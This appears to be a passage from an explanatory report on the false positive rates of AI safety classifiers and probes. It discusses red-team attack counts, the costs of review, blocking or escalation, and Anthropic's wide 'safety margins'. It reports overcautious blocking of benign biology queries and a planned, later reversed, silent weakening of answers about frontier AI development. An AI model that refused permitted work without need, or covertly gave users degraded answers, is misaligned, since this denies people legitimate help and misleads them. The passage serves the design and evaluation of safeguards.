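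The 0.05% includes any correct refusals and doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. Attackers paid by Anthropic found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade without a probe. At the rate without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two, so these counts don't show that adding the probe made the system more robust.

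### What happens to a flagged request

At an FPR of 0.7%, the selected Gemini probe would raise 7,000 false alarms per million short ordinary requests. What they cost depends on the response:

- **Review.** If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, 7,000 alarms take 233 hours. With one attack per thousand requests and the miss rate for short attacks, about one flagged request in nine would be harmful.
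- **Blocking.** The system refuses 7,000 legitimate requests, and nobody corrects the mistake unless the users complain.
- **Escalation.** A second classifier reads 7,000 more requests. If it were Flash, and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 21 false alarms would remain. If the probe also flagged every ordinary request that Flash wrongly flags, about 3,000 would remain.

Anthropic's probe escalates 55,000 requests per million, and its whole system refuses 500 per million. Anthropic explains that the first stage can have a higher false positive rate because it passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. A score may therefore be high enough to justify escalation but not refusal, so the two need separate thresholds.

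Another possible response is to send the user's request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent them to a less capable model. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* uses the term "safety margin" for deliberately setting classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin for cyber requests and said that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

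These statements describe the direction of the trade-off but give no threshold or FPR. They also refer to safety classifiers in general, so they are not evidence about probes specifically.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He says 5% of use is sent back to the older Opus model, and argues that the realistic alternative was to give users Opus all the time. On that view, a user who triggers a false alarm loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which is much less than they would lose from a refusal. The argument is weaker for a biologist, who could hardly use Fable 5 for her work at all.

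Whether users know about the response also matters. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million. It reversed the decision within 48 hours. Users can rephrase the request or appeal if the fallback is visible, but they may rely on an answer if they don't know it was weakened.

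Later classifiers were narrower. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said the classifiers on that model would trigger 85% less often, and the share of tasks in the FrontierBench benchmark that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%. Neither figure is an FPR on ordinary traffic, so an operator can't convert either one into false alarms per million requests.
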